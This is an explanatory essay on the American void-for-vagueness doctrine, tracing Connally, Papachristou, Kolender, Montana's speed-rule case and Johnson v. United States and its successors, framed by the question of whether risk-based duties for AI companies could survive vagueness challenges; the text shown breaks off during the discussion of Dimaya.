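# Void-for-vagueness limits on laws that require estimating risk, and what they mean for AI catastrophe duties

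## What the void-for-vagueness rule forbids

The void-for-vagueness rule of American constitutional law bars courts from enforcing a statute, or part of one, if its wording does not tell people what they must do or avoid, or if it leaves police, prosecutors and judges free to decide for themselves whom to punish. Criminal defendants often invoke the rule, but it also applies to civil statutes.

The void-for-vagueness rule matters for laws that make a duty depend on how dangerous something is, such as the duty not to drive too fast for the conditions. A legislature might similarly forbid AI companies to release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of mass casualties. Nobody could tell whether a company had broken that law without estimating the risk, and estimates might differ widely. Whether American courts would uphold such a duty depends on what the vagueness rule forbids.

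Judges derived the rule from two clauses of the Constitution, neither of which mentions vagueness. Under the Fifth Amendment, the federal government may not deprive anyone of "life, liberty, or property, without due process of law". The Fourteenth Amendment holds state and local governments to the same standard, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *The Void-for-Vagueness Doctrine in Criminal Law* (2025). On this reasoning, a government that jails someone under a rule nobody could have understood denies that person due process, however fair the trial. The rule also keeps lawmaking with the legislature. In *United States v. Davis* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court declared, "A vague law is no law at all," since only Congress may write new federal crimes. If Congress leaves a crime undefined, officers and judges end up defining it.

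### Fair notice

Fair notice means that a person of ordinary intelligence can tell, before acting, what the law forbids or requires. The classic statement of this requirement comes from a dispute over a wage difference of forty cents a day.

In the 1920s Oklahoma required contractors on state projects to pay "not less than the current rate of per diem wages in the locality." A violation carried a fine of $50 to $500 or three to six months' imprisonment, and each day of underpayment counted as a new offense. The General Construction Company was building bridges in the state, including one near the town of Cleveland, and paid some of its laborers $3.20 a day. The Commissioner of Labor told the company that the current rate was $3.60 and threatened to prosecute. But his survey of employers in the area had found daily wages from $3 to $4.05, and the company's 25 laborers earned from $3.20 to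 $6.50. The company sued to stop the state from enforcing the law.

In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the company, holding that a criminal statute violates due process when "men of common intelligence must necessarily guess at its meaning" and disagree about how it applies. The Oklahoma law required state contractors to pay at least the current wage rate in the locality of the work. Justice Sutherland found both terms uncertain. Wages varied with the work and the worker, and the statute did not specify which wage in that range was the current rate. The boundaries of the "locality" were also unclear. Oklahoma's supreme court had defined the word as the neighborhood, or "near the place", but that did not settle how near. Sutherland observed that two men walking away from the work site would probably not agree on the point at which they had left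 the locality.

Sutherland accepted that a statute could be clear enough without a number. Courts had upheld some earlier laws because they used technical terms that people in the trade understood. Others used words with a settled meaning in the common law (the rules that judges have built up case by case), even if those words involved a matter of degree on which estimates might differ. In other cases, the subject of the law supplied a standard of some sort. Sutherland admitted that the line between laws that were clear enough and laws that were not was sometimes hard to state. Critics think it is still hard, and McCarl, in *Incoherent and Indefensible*, calls the doctrine "a confusing conceptual thicket".

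### Arbitrary enforcement

A law can also be void for vagueness because it gives officials too much freedom. Jacksonville, Florida, had an ordinance, descended from early English law, against "rogues and vagabonds", "common night walkers", "habitual loafers" and people "wandering or strolling around from place to place without any lawful purpose". The penalty was up to 90 days in jail, a $500 fine, or both. Eight people convicted under the ordinance took their cases to the U.S. Supreme Court in *Papachristou v. City of Jacksonville* (1972).

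Four of them, two white women and two black men, were driving from a restaurant to a nightclub when officers arrested them for "prowling by auto", an offense that the ordinance did not list. The officers denied that race was a factor. They said the car had stopped near a used-car lot that burglars had broken into several times, though there was no evidence of a break-in that night. In another arrest, officers charged a man with loitering for standing in a driveway, though they admitted that he was standing there only because they had ordered him to.

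The Court held the ordinance void on both grounds. A resident who read it could not tell an innocent evening walk from a crime, and it covered so much ordinary behavior that the police could arrest almost anyone they disliked. The police would have had that power even if everyone in Jacksonville had memorized the ordinance, which is why arbitrary enforcement counts as a separate ground from poor notice.

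The wording that courts now quote comes from a later case, *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983). A California statute required people who loitered or wandered on the streets to identify themselves to an officer who asked, and a state court had read it to require "credible and reliable" identification. Police stopped or arrested Edward Lawson about 15 times under this statute in less than two years. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Lawson and said that a criminal law must be clear enough for ordinary people to know what it forbids, and must not "encourage arbitrary and discriminatory enforcement".

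Justice O'Connor considered the enforcement half of this formula more important. It requires a legislature to give the police at least minimal guidelines, which California had not done. At oral argument, lawyers defending the statute said that a jogger without papers might satisfy it by giving a name and address, or might have to answer questions about the route, depending on the officer. The Congressional Research Service suggests that a list of acceptable documents might have changed the result.

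How much precision courts demand varies with the kind of law, and they demand more of criminal statutes than of civil ones.

### Vague, ambiguous and broad laws

Many statutes are unclear without being vague in the constitutional sense. Suppose a law requires a company to report an accident "within two days" without specifying whether weekends count. The phrase has two possible meanings, and once a court chooses one, the rule is clear. Lawyers call such a law ambiguous. According to the *Texas Law Review* article *Vagueness as Impossibility*, an ambiguous statute has a finite number of possible meanings, while a vague statute has no set, discernible meaning. Nobody contends that ambiguity violates due process. In criminal cases, judges can address it with the rule of lenity, under which they read penal statutes strictly.

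The Supreme Court declined to save Oklahoma's wage law by similarly reading "current rate" to mean the lowest rate or the average. Sutherland wrote that any such choice could just as easily frustrate what the legislature wanted as further it, because nothing in the statute favored one figure over another. By choosing one, the judges would have been writing the wage law themselves.

Justice Clarence Thomas disputes that the old cases support the modern rule. He has argued that the doctrine grew entirely out of early decisions in which judges were only applying lenity to ambiguous statutes. If he is right, the Constitution gives courts no power to strike a law down for vagueness. The Court has not followed him, and it voided federal provisions as vague in 2015, 2018 and 2019.

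A law may also be clear but forbid too much. An ordinance that barred everyone from the streets after nine in the evening would be easy to understand, but it would punish people for things the Constitution entitles them to do. In free-speech cases this fault is called overbreadth. McCarl describes it as a "close cousin" of vagueness, and judges do not always distinguish the two. In Lawson's case, the trial court called the California statute overbroad because it punished people for failing to identify themselves when the police had no probable cause to arrest them. The Supreme Court called the same statute vague. A legislature can fix an overbroad law by forbidding less, but to fix a vague one it must spell out what the law forbids.

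### Facial and as-applied challenges

In an as-applied challenge, a defendant argues that the law was too unclear about their own conduct. In a facial challenge, the challenger argues that the law is void as written, against everyone.

Courts usually ask first whether a law is vague as applied to the particular defendant, and the resulting rulings can be very narrow. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a ban on machine guns with an exception for possession "by or under the authority of" a police department. A court held the law vague as applied to the lead rifle instructor of a state police force, since no reasonable officer in that job could have worked out whether the position and a supervisor's approval amounted to "authority". The ruling did not protect ordinary machine gun owners. The Service also cites a law against distributing substances "substantially similar"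 to controlled drugs. A court found it vague as applied to certain defendants because there was no scientific consensus on whether their product was an analogue of a banned drug.

Facial challenges are harder to win. Outside free-speech cases, the Supreme Court has sometimes said that a law is void on its face only if it is vague in every application, so a single clear case would save it. The Court's majority rejected that view in *Johnson v. United States* (2015), a case about a federal sentencing law. It noted that the Court had long ago struck down a ban on "unjust or unreasonable" grocery prices, even though a thousand dollars for a pound of sugar would obviously be both. Exactly when a facial challenge is proper remains unsettled.

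Judges presume that a statute is valid, and they are supposed to adopt a narrower reading if one will cure the vagueness. If they find none, the effect depends on the type of challenge. A successful as-applied challenge protects that defendant and leaves the statute in force. After a successful facial challenge, officials can no longer enforce the void provision against anyone, but the rest of the statute may survive, and the legislature can rewrite the provision more clearly. A challenger does not always have to break the law first. The General Construction Company, for example, obtained its injunction while prosecution was only a threat.

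### Laws that depend on an estimate of risk

A risk-based duty is a legal obligation or prohibition whose application depends on a judgment of how likely some harm is. People may be unsure which facts, scenarios and method to use in estimating the risk (measurement uncertainty), or how much risk triggers the law (threshold uncertainty). Either can exist without the other. Two engineers might agree that a dam has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing this year but disagree about whether that is "unreasonable". If the statute instead fixed the limit at one in a thousand, they might disagree about whether the dam exceeds it.

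Montana's "basic rule" for driving set no numerical speed limit. As worded in the Montana Code Annotated's *Speed restrictions* (1997), it required drivers to go no faster than was "reasonable and proper under the conditions". They had to consider the traffic, their brakes, the vehicle's weight, the road's grade, width and surface, and the view ahead. In March 1996 a highway patrolman followed Rudy Stanko's nearly new Camaro for about eight miles at a steady 85 miles per hour, then ticketed him. The road was dry and almost empty, in full daylight, but it was narrow and hilly, with curves and an occasional frost heave. Two juries in succession convicted Stanko.

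The Montana Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998) by four votes to three and held the speed rule void on its face. The majority objected that the statute listed factors without saying how to weigh them when they conflicted, as the good car and empty road did with the hills and frost heaves. A proper answer would have required calculating sight and stopping distances, which the majority thought was a job for highway engineers and beyond the average driver. The majority also objected that the legislature had set no threshold, leaving police, judges and juries to decide "how fast is too fast." At oral argument, the court asked the state's Attorney General what speed would certainly be legal for someone in a sound new car, on a clear day and a dry, quiet interstate. The Attorney General answered that it would depend, ultimately on an officer's discretion.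 Montana had about 190 officers on the road who would each exercise that discretion.

In dissent, Chief Justice Turnage noted that the rule dated from 1955 and that drivers had apparently understood it for forty-three years. Justice Regnier, also dissenting, thought that 85 miles per hour was plainly unreasonable on that stretch of road, and that Stanko therefore had no standing to challenge the rule on its face. The decision rests on Montana's constitution and does not bind courts elsewhere, although the majority took much of its reasoning from *Kolender* and other federal cases.

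A posted speed limit removes both uncertainties, because drivers can read their speed on the speedometer and the threshold on the sign. Montana adopted one after the ruling, with a top speed of 75 miles per hour on its interstates, as the Deseret News reported in *Sky no longer the limit on montanabahn*. The legislature still has to estimate the danger, but it does so once, in advance, and drivers do not have to guess the result. The drawback is that a fixed limit does not adjust to conditions, so driving 74 on black ice is within the limit and driving 80 on an empty, straight road is over it.

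A state needs a looser rule to deal with black ice, and the Montana majority did not object to that. It said the state could still use its reckless and careless driving laws against motorists who lost control or endangered others. Those laws also require judgments of risk, but about what a particular driver did on a particular road. The sentencing law in *Johnson* left judges uncertain about both how to measure risk and how much risk was enough, and they had to apply it to an imagined typical crime rather than to actual conduct.

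## Johnson v. United States: the clause, the failed tests and the holding

*Johnson* concerned the punishment for felons who possess firearms, which federal law forbids. At the time, an offender ordinarily faced up to 10 years in prison. The Armed Career Criminal Act of 1984 raised the sentence to between 15 years and life if the offender already had three convictions for a "violent felony" or a "serious drug offense". How a judge classified a single old conviction could therefore add five or more years to a sentence.

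The Act at first counted only robberies and burglaries. Congress widened it in 1986, according to a comment on the case in the Harvard Law Review. A felony then qualified as violent if its legal definition included using, attempting or threatening physical force against someone, or if it was burglary, arson, extortion or a crime involving explosives. It also qualified if it involved other "conduct that presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another." Lawyers call these last words the residual clause.

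Samuel Johnson, a felon in Minnesota, came to the FBI's attention in 2010 through his involvement in a white-supremacist group. He told undercover agents that he had made explosives and planned to attack the Mexican consulate, "progressive bookstores" and "liberals", and he showed them an AK-47 and a large stock of ammunition. He pleaded guilty to possessing a firearm as a felon. Whether the 15-year minimum applied depended only on three earlier convictions, for robbery, attempted robbery and possessing a short-barreled (sawed-off) shotgun. Possessing a gun involves no force and is not on the Act's list, so the shotgun conviction could count only under the residual clause. The trial judge counted it and sentenced Johnson to 15 years, and the appeals court affirmed.

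Johnson had argued in the lower courts that the clause was too vague, but he asked the U.S. Supreme Court only whether the shotgun conviction counted. The Justices heard the case in November 2014, then raised the vagueness question themselves and called the lawyers back in April 2015 to argue it.

### How judges estimated the risk of a crime

Police had found the shotgun in a car in a public parking lot, along with five bags of marijuana, after two people reported that Johnson and another man had offered to sell them drugs. These facts help show how dangerous Johnson had been with the gun, but the sentencing judge had to ignore them. Under the categorical approach, which the Court adopted in *Taylor v. United States* (1990), judges classify a past crime by how the law defines it, regardless of what the offender did. One reason is that the Act refers to people who have three "convictions"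 rather than people who have committed three violent acts. Another is that a judge may have no way to reconstruct an old crime, since a guilty plea may leave no record of the facts.

The categorical approach is easy to apply when the question is whether a crime's definition includes force, because the judge need only read the definition. Risk is harder. The same crime can be harmless on one occasion and lethal on another, and no criminal code gives the odds. The Court therefore told judges to picture the "ordinary case" of the crime. In practice this meant that a judge had to:

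1. set aside what the defendant had actually done;
2. imagine how people ordinarily commit the crime;
3. imagine what would happen next;
4. judge how likely it was that somebody would get hurt; and
5. decide whether that risk was "serious", using burglary, arson, extortion and explosives crimes as the yardstick.

The Court reasoned that judges must count injuries that might follow a crime, as well as those that the criminal act itself might cause, because Congress had included burglary and extortion in the Act's list. Breaking into a house or demanding money with a threat does not normally injure anyone. These crimes are dangerous because the burglar may run into a resident and the extortionist may turn violent later. Congress did not specify how far ahead judges should look. For the shotgun offense, a judge might count only the chance that the gun would go off by accident in its owner's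 hands, or might add the chance that the owner would later rob someone with it.

### Four crimes and four tests

Before *Johnson*, the Court had applied the residual clause to four crimes, and it used a different test each time.

In *James v. United States* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court considered attempted burglary in Florida. Five Justices compared it with completed burglary, the closest crime on the Act's list, and found the risks comparable. They imagined that a police officer, a security guard or a neighborhood-watch volunteer might spot an armed burglar, or a homeowner might give chase, and that violence would follow. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, imagined the occupant yelling "Who's there?" from a window and the burglar running away. Both stories are believable, and the Act gave judges no way to decide which was ordinary.

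The analogue test was also limited, because most crimes have no counterpart on the statute's list. It helped with attempted burglary because burglary was listed. Scalia asked whether drunk driving, by contrast, was more like burglary, arson, extortion or a crime involving explosives.

The next year, in *Begay v. United States* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether drunk driving was a violent felony. Larry Begay had 12 convictions for it, and New Mexico treats the fourth and any later ones as felonies. Alcohol-related crashes had killed more than 17,000 people in 2006, and Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the majority, assumed that drunk driving presented a serious potential risk of injury. But the Court held that it was not a violent felony, because a crime had to resemble the listed ones in kind as well as in degree of risk. The listed crimes, Breyer wrote, typically involve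 "purposeful", "violent" and "aggressive" conduct.

Breyer reasoned from the purpose of the Act, which was to single out people who would be especially dangerous with a gun. A history of drunk driving shows callousness about risk, but it does not suggest someone who "might deliberately point the gun and pull the trigger." If risk alone were enough, the 15-year minimum would also apply to reckless polluters and to seamen whose inattention caused accidents.

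This was a sensible account of whom Congress had in mind, but it did little to help judges with other crimes, because they still had to imagine how people typically committed each one. The *Johnson* majority added that the four listed crimes were not much more similar in kind than in degree of risk, and that "aggressive conduct" was unclear. The Court had already backed away from the test in 2011, when it called the test's wording an addition to the statutory text and confined *Begay* to crimes that a person can commit through recklessness or negligence, or with no guilty state of mind.

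The U.S. Supreme Court had much better evidence in *Chambers v. United States* (2009). Deondery Chambers had an Illinois conviction for failing to report to prison, which Illinois treats as a form of escape. Nearly every federal appeals court had held that all escapes were violent felonies, reasoning that any escape is "a powder keg" that may or may not explode. The appeals court in Chambers's case followed its precedent but said that data would be useful, and the U.S. Sentencing Commission, which writes the federal sentencing guidelines, then collected some.

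U.S. Sentencing Commission staff identified 461 federal cases for the *Report on Federal Escape Offenses in Fiscal Years 2006 and 2007* (2008) and dropped 47 that had too little information. They sorted the other 414 by type of escape and checked each for force, weapons and injury, both during the escape and when police caught the offender.

| Type of escape | Cases | Force or threat | Weapon | Injury |
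|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving a secure prison or jail | 64 | 10 | 20 | 7 |
| Leaving an officer's custody | 13 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Walking away from nonsecure custody | 177 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Failing to report | 42 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Failing to return | 118 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| All escapes | 414 | 14 | 30 | 12 |

In the 160 cases of failing to report or return, nobody used force or got hurt. Five of the offenders were found with weapons when they were arrested. All nine Justices agreed that failing to report was not a violent felony.

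In *Johnson*, Scalia objected that tens of thousands of other federal and state crimes had no comparable report, and that any existing studies might be flawed, lean toward rarer forms of the crime or contradict one another. All 414 cases in the escape report were federal, although Chambers's conviction came from a state court. The Commission had also sampled state escapes but left them out because most of their files lacked the necessary details.

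The answer also depended on how one grouped the cases. Someone was injured in 2.9 percent of all the escapes and in none of the failures to report. As the Commission noted, the same appeals court had once held that a 2 percent injury rate was a serious risk. By that standard, escape as a whole would be a violent felony, but failing to report would not.

The last of the four crimes was fleeing from the police in a car. Marcus Sykes had driven through traffic, on the wrong side of the road and across yards with bystanders in them, before going through a fence and hitting the back of a house. Under the categorical approach, the court could not consider any of this. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Sykes v. United States* (2011), Justice Anthony Kennedy relied mainly on the common-sense argument that a driver who flees dares the officer to give chase, and chases are dangerous. He cited statistics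 to confirm it. In 7,737 police pursuits, 313 officers and bystanders were injured, or slightly over 4 per 100 pursuits. The rates for two of the crimes on the Act's list were lower, at 3.2 injuries per 100 burglaries and 3.3 per 100 arsons.

The Indiana crime covered everything from a high-speed chase to failing to stop at once when an officer signaled. An Indiana court had upheld the conviction of a man who drove on for a mile, past two gas stations and a McDonald's, before he pulled over. A court cannot tell by common sense whether he or Sykes was the ordinary offender. The statistics did not settle the question either, because they covered police pursuits across 30 states, whether or not the drivers resembled people convicted under Indiana's law. Kennedy also cited research in which anywhere from 4 to 17 percent of chases ended in injury. That range is far wider than the difference between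 pursuits and burglaries, which was about one injury per hundred.

Scalia dissented again, arguing as he had in *James* that the clause was unconstitutionally vague. The majority replied that the clause stated "an intelligible principle" and that Congress could write laws in general terms.

### Two uncertainties together

Four years later Scalia wrote the Court's opinion in *Johnson*, joined by five other Justices. The Court held that two features of the residual clause together made it void.

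One problem was uncertainty about how to measure risk. Judges had to imagine an ordinary case of the crime and estimate its risk, but they had no agreed way to decide what an ordinary case was. Scalia asked whether the ordinary witness tamperer offers a bribe or threatens violence. He repeated a question from Alex Kozinski, a federal appeals judge, who had asked whether judges should rely on statistics, surveys, experts, Google or gut instinct.

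The other problem was threshold uncertainty. Judges did not know how much risk made a crime violent. The word "serious" was imprecise, and the list of crimes made the threshold even less clear. Judges had to compare other crimes with the listed ones, but the danger of each listed crime depended on how they imagined it. A burglar might enter an occupied home at night or an empty one by day. An extortionist might threaten a beating in person or send a letter threatening to reveal an embarrassing secret.

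Scalia wrote that each of the clause's uncertainties, about how to measure a risk and about how much risk is too much, "may be tolerable in isolation", but that combining them produced "more unpredictability and arbitrariness than the Due Process Clause tolerates." The decision therefore does not establish that either uncertainty alone makes a law void. It also does not guarantee that such a law is valid, because Scalia wrote only that each uncertainty "may be" tolerable.

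The Court struck down the whole residual clause and sent Johnson's case back to the lower courts. The rest of the definition of a violent felony, including the four listed crimes, remained in force.

Scalia found further evidence of vagueness in the lower courts, where judges disagreed about what they were supposed to consider. In deciding whether conspiracy was a violent felony, the Eleventh Circuit had looked only at the danger of the agreement itself, while the Fourth Circuit had also considered how likely the conspirators were to carry it out. For statutory rape, the Second Circuit had focused on offenders much older than the victim, while the Seventh had also considered couples close in age. Scalia gave less weight to the courts' conflicting results, since even clear laws produce close cases.

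Courts also split over battery of a police officer, which can be committed with the slightest touch. The Tenth Circuit thought such a touch might lead to violence, but the Fourth Circuit thought it a disservice to the police to assume that officers would react violently instead of relying on their training.

Justice Samuel Alito, the only dissenter, thought the majority had exaggerated the confusion over the clause. He argued that for many crimes nobody disputed that it applied. The Supreme Court got a skewed picture because one of its main jobs was to resolve splits among courts, so lawyers mostly brought it cases on which courts had split. He added that the Justices had also disagreed repeatedly about the Confrontation Clause, which gives defendants the right to face the witnesses against them, and nobody had concluded that it had no meaning.

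Alito was right that one cannot infer much from the number of splits. His point is weaker against Scalia's examples, in which judges looking at the same crime counted different things. Scalia also quoted Alito's own statement in *Chambers* that the clause was "nearly impossible to apply consistently".

The majority also had to overrule the parts of *James* and *Sykes* that had rejected the vagueness argument. Scalia noted that both discussions were brief, that the parties had not fully argued the point, and that the Court had considered only whether the phrase "serious potential risk" was too imprecise, not the problem of applying it to an imaginary crime. He added that this kind of mistake becomes apparent over time, when later decisions fail to become more predictable. Alito replied that nothing had changed since 2011 except that the Court had grown tired of these cases. By his count, eight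 of the nine Justices in *Sykes* had thought the clause workable.

### Risk laws that the Court left alone

Dozens of other criminal laws use phrases such as "substantial risk", "grave risk" and "unreasonable risk". The Government attached a 99-page appendix of examples to its brief. Alito wrote that the decision would be "a nuclear explosion" if all of these laws were unconstitutional.

Scalia answered that those laws were safe, partly because almost none of them tied the phrase to a confusing list of examples. He repeated a comparison from his dissent in *James*, that people understand "shades of red" well enough on its own but would be much less sure of it after a list of fire-engine red, light pink, maroon and navy blue. Burglary and extortion made the Act's list confusing in much the same way as navy blue does, because they often injure nobody.

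He gave more weight to the fact that almost all the other laws required a judgment about what a particular defendant had done on a particular occasion. The Court did not doubt, "as a general matter", that a law may apply a qualitative standard such as "substantial risk" to real-world conduct. It had accepted in *Nash v. United States* (1913) that people must sometimes judge a matter of degree correctly or face punishment.

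A jury deciding whether a driver created a substantial risk of death may disagree about what "substantial" means, but witnesses can testify about how fast the car was going, how wet the road was and who was crossing it. A judge applying the residual clause had no such facts, because the judge had to assess the risk posed by an imagined ordinary case of the crime rather than by what the defendant did.

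The Government and Alito also argued that the clause should survive because some crimes were plainly covered. Scalia doubted that there were so many easy cases. One of the Government's examples was rioting in a Connecticut prison, which sounds violent. But Connecticut's definition covered any organized disobedience to the prison's rules, so the ordinary case might be a full riot, a food fight in the cafeteria or a peaceful refusal to move. Scalia added that clear cases do not save a vague law anyway, citing the Court's old ruling on grocery prices. The Court had also struck down a Cincinnati ordinance against annoying passersby on the sidewalk, even though spitting in someone's face would clearly count as annoying.

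Alito thought this badly misread the precedents. The Cincinnati case involved freedom of assembly, for which the Court applies stricter rules. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), which Scalia did not discuss, the Court had said that a law is void for vagueness only if it is vague in all its applications, and had upheld an ordinance because it clearly covered at least some of the goods a shop was selling. Alito also listed crimes whose danger he thought nobody could seriously question, such as attempted rape, attempted arson and attempted kidnapping, which the residual clause no longer covered after *Johnson*.

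The majority's position greatly helps people who bring facial challenges. In *The Supreme Court's Johnson v. United States Ruling*, Debold and Mondl (2015) pointed out that even a defendant whose past crime clearly fell within the residual clause could now have the clause struck down. They welcomed the change, and Debold had helped write a brief supporting Johnson.

### Whether the Court could have saved the clause

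Alito's main complaint was that the Court had created the problem. The Act does not mention an ordinary case. The Court adopted the categorical approach in *Taylor*, a case about the meaning of "burglary", and later applied it to the residual clause. Alito argued that judges could avoid the problem by looking at what the defendant had done instead of imagining an ordinary version of the crime.

He found support for this reading in the Act's words. The part of the definition about force refers to the "element" of a crime, which the prosecution must prove to get a conviction. The residual clause refers to "conduct", which suggests what an offender did beyond the elements. Legislatures almost always write risk standards for juries to apply to facts. If the clause was nearly incomprehensible when applied to an ordinary case, that was good evidence that Congress had meant something else. Since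 judges are supposed to save a statute if they can, his reading only had to be reasonable, not the best one.

Alito also thought his reading fairer to defendants. Suppose one crime leads to injury 10 percent of the time and another 90 percent of the time. Under the categorical approach, someone who committed the safer crime in a very dangerous way might escape the longer sentence, while someone who committed the riskier crime without endangering anyone would receive it. Under Alito's reading, the sentence would depend on what the defendant had actually done. The prosecution would have to prove the facts, so missing records would help the defendant, and a jury could decide whether the conduct was risky enough if the Constitution required one.

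The majority declined to abandon the categorical approach, partly because the Government had not asked it to. Alito had an easy answer to that, since Johnson had not asked the Court to consider vagueness either. The majority's stronger reasons came from *Taylor*, which had noted that the Act counts convictions and that judges cannot reliably reconstruct old crimes. Alito would also have had judges consult the facts for the residual clause but ignore them for burglary, though both appear in the same sentence of the Act. But he needed only a reasonable reading to save the clause, and the majority did not really explain why his was unreasonable.

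The two sides were closer on the constitutional question than Alito's tone suggests. He observed that the majority had "all but" conceded that the clause would be valid if it referred to real-world conduct. No Justice argued that a phrase like "serious potential risk" was too vague to apply to what a defendant had actually done.

Alito also argued, apart from his rereading of the clause, that fair notice exists to keep the law from trapping innocent people and so matters less for a sentencing rule. Johnson knew that felons may not possess guns, but could not have predicted the length of his sentence. That was all he lacked notice of, and Alito did not think due process entitled a "prospective criminal" to work it out in advance. The majority answered briefly that the ban on vagueness covers laws that fix sentences as well as laws that define crimes.

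Kennedy and Justice Clarence Thomas thought Johnson should win without any constitutional ruling. Kennedy agreed with Alito that the clause was not vague, whether judges looked at the ordinary case or at the facts, and with Thomas that possessing a short-barreled shotgun was not a violent felony. On this view, Johnson's 15-year sentence was wrong, but the clause would have remained in force.

Thomas reasoned that the danger of an illegal shotgun comes from using it, a further choice the owner may never make. Someone who keeps a gun has not yet threatened anybody, unlike a driver who flees and has therefore already provoked the police. In reported cases, one such shotgun was locked in a cabinet in an empty house, another was in the trunk of a car, and a third had no firing pin.

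Alito thought possessing a sawed-off shotgun was dangerous in the ordinary case. Criminals like these guns because they are easy to hide and devastating at close range, and law-abiding people rarely have a use for them. Congress has required owners to register them since 1934. Eleven states and the District of Columbia banned them, and another 28 states made it a crime to possess an unregistered one. He considered it "fanciful" to suppose that people who risked a heavy penalty to own such a weapon were unlikely to use it violently.

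Thomas and Alito both believed that judges could apply the residual clause in a principled way, and both applied the ordinary-case test to the same crime. Thomas looked at how people had stored their shotguns, while Alito looked at why criminals want them and how legislatures had responded, and they reached opposite answers. Such a disagreement alone does not make a law vague, but it supports the majority's complaint that judges could not agree on what to look at.

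### Thomas's doubts about the vagueness rule

Thomas also traced the history behind his doubts about the vagueness rule, beginning with judges who applied lenity. When Parliament made it a capital crime to steal "sheep, or other cattle", English judges found the last words too loose to create a capital crime and applied the law only to sheep. In 1790 Congress passed a law that made unlicensed people in Indian country forfeit any goods of a kind "usually vended to the Indians". Thomas thought this law was much more open to arbitrary enforcement than the residual clause.

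His best example is a law that made it a capital crime to "make a revolt" on a ship. In 1815 Justice Bushrod Washington, sitting as a trial judge, found so many definitions of the phrase that he would not recommend a conviction, but he did not declare the law void. Eleven years later, writing for the Supreme Court, he supplied a definition, and courts could keep applying the statute.

According to Thomas, the modern rule appeared only in the late nineteenth century, when railroads and other companies began to challenge laws that regulated their business. The Supreme Court first struck down a law for vagueness under the Due Process Clause in 1914. Thomas was troubled by the rule's resemblance to substantive due process, the doctrine under which judges strike down laws for interfering too much with certain liberties, even if the procedure is fair. He said the Court used both doctrines against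 economic regulation in the early twentieth century and against abortion laws later. He warned that "indefiniteness" is itself an indefinite idea, which judges can use to get rid of laws they dislike. "Due process of law" may originally have meant only that the government must act according to existing law, in which case a vague statute would satisfy the clause. Thomas did not resolve that question.

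Debold and Mondl replied that vagueness and substantive due process differ in kind. In a substantive due process case, judges ask whether the government has a good enough reason to restrict someone's liberty. In a vagueness case, they ask only whether it gave adequate warning, and the right to notice is much older than the Constitution. This is a good answer to the charge that the two doctrines are the same under different names, but it does not answer Thomas's historical argument, because the early judges cared about notice too. Washington wrote in 1815 that people should be able to know which acts to avoid, and he protected the sailors in that case without striking down the statute.

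## How later decisions defined the reach of Johnson

*Johnson* did not make clear which of the residual clause's faults made it unconstitutional. Scalia blamed two uncertainties in combination, but he also criticized the list of crimes and pointed to years of failed attempts to find a workable test. A similar clause might have only some of these faults. Between 2016 and 2019 the Supreme Court decided four cases on how far the ruling reached, and in two of them it struck down another clause.

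### Old sentences and advisory guidelines

Gregory Welch pleaded guilty in 2010 to possessing a gun as a felon and received the 15-year minimum. One of his earlier convictions was for a Florida robbery whose victim said Welch had punched him in the mouth and taken his gold bracelet. The appeals court counted the robbery under the residual clause alone. Welch later challenged the sentence without a lawyer and asked the court to wait for *Johnson*. A judge turned him down less than three weeks before the Supreme Court invalidated the clause.

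In *Welch v. United States* (2016), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed people sentenced under the clause years earlier to challenge their sentences under *Johnson*. New constitutional rules generally help prisoners whose appeals are over only if the rules change what the law punishes, rather than procedure. Seven Justices held that *Johnson* had made such a change, because an offender who had faced at least 15 years under the clause now faced at most 10. Justice Thomas dissented.

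Kennedy, who wrote the opinion, also had to explain why the clause had failed. He wrote that it failed because judges had to assess "the hypothetical risk posed by an abstract generic version of the offense", not because it used the phrase "serious potential risk". He repeated Scalia's assurance that *Johnson* did not threaten laws about the riskiness of a particular person's conduct. Kennedy had not thought the clause vague in 2015, and Alito, who had dissented then, joined his opinion, so this account of *Johnson* had support beyond the original majority.

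The next case concerned the federal sentencing guidelines, which recommend a range of sentences to judges and contained a residual clause worded identically to the one in the Armed Career Criminal Act. Travis Beckles, a felon, was caught with a sawed-off shotgun, as Johnson had once been. Under the guidelines' commentary, his possession of the gun was a crime of violence. With his earlier drug convictions, this made the recommended sentence 30 years to life, and the judge gave him 30 years.

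In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Beckles v. United States* (2017), all seven Justices who took part ruled against Beckles, though two agreed only with the result. Thomas, writing for the other five, reasoned that nobody can challenge the guidelines for vagueness because they have been only advisory since 2005, though he did not find the clause any clearer than before. Congress had long let judges choose any sentence within a wide range with almost no guidance, and the Court had never considered that unconstitutionally vague. Adding even unclear guidance could hardly make it so. Perfectly clear guidelines would not have given Beckles notice of his sentence either, since the judge could have disagreed with them and imposed 30 years anyway.

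Beckles v. United States held that defendants cannot challenge the advisory federal Sentencing Guidelines as void for vagueness, because the guidelines only guide a judge's choice of sentence. This reasoning understates how much the guidelines matter, since federal judges must still start from them. The Government had agreed with Beckles that defendants could bring such challenges, so the Court appointed a lawyer to argue the other side. Under the ruling, an unclear provision of criminal law is void for vagueness only if it defines an offense or fixes the range of punishment.

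### A clause without a list of crimes

James Dimaya, a native of the Philippines, had lived lawfully in the United States since 1992. After his second California conviction for first-degree burglary, the Government tried to deport him. Immigration law makes deportation almost certain for a noncitizen convicted of an "aggravated felony", which includes any "crime of violence" with a prison term of at least a year. Section 16 of the federal criminal code defined "crime of violence", and part (b) of the definition covered any felony that "by its nature, involves a substantial risk" that someone may use physical force against a person or property "in the course of committing the offense."

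The Government conceded that judges applying section 16(b) had to imagine the ordinary case of a crime. But it argued that the clause was clearer than the one in *Johnson* because section 16(b) had no confusing list of example crimes, concerned force instead of injury, and excluded anything that might happen after the crime was over.

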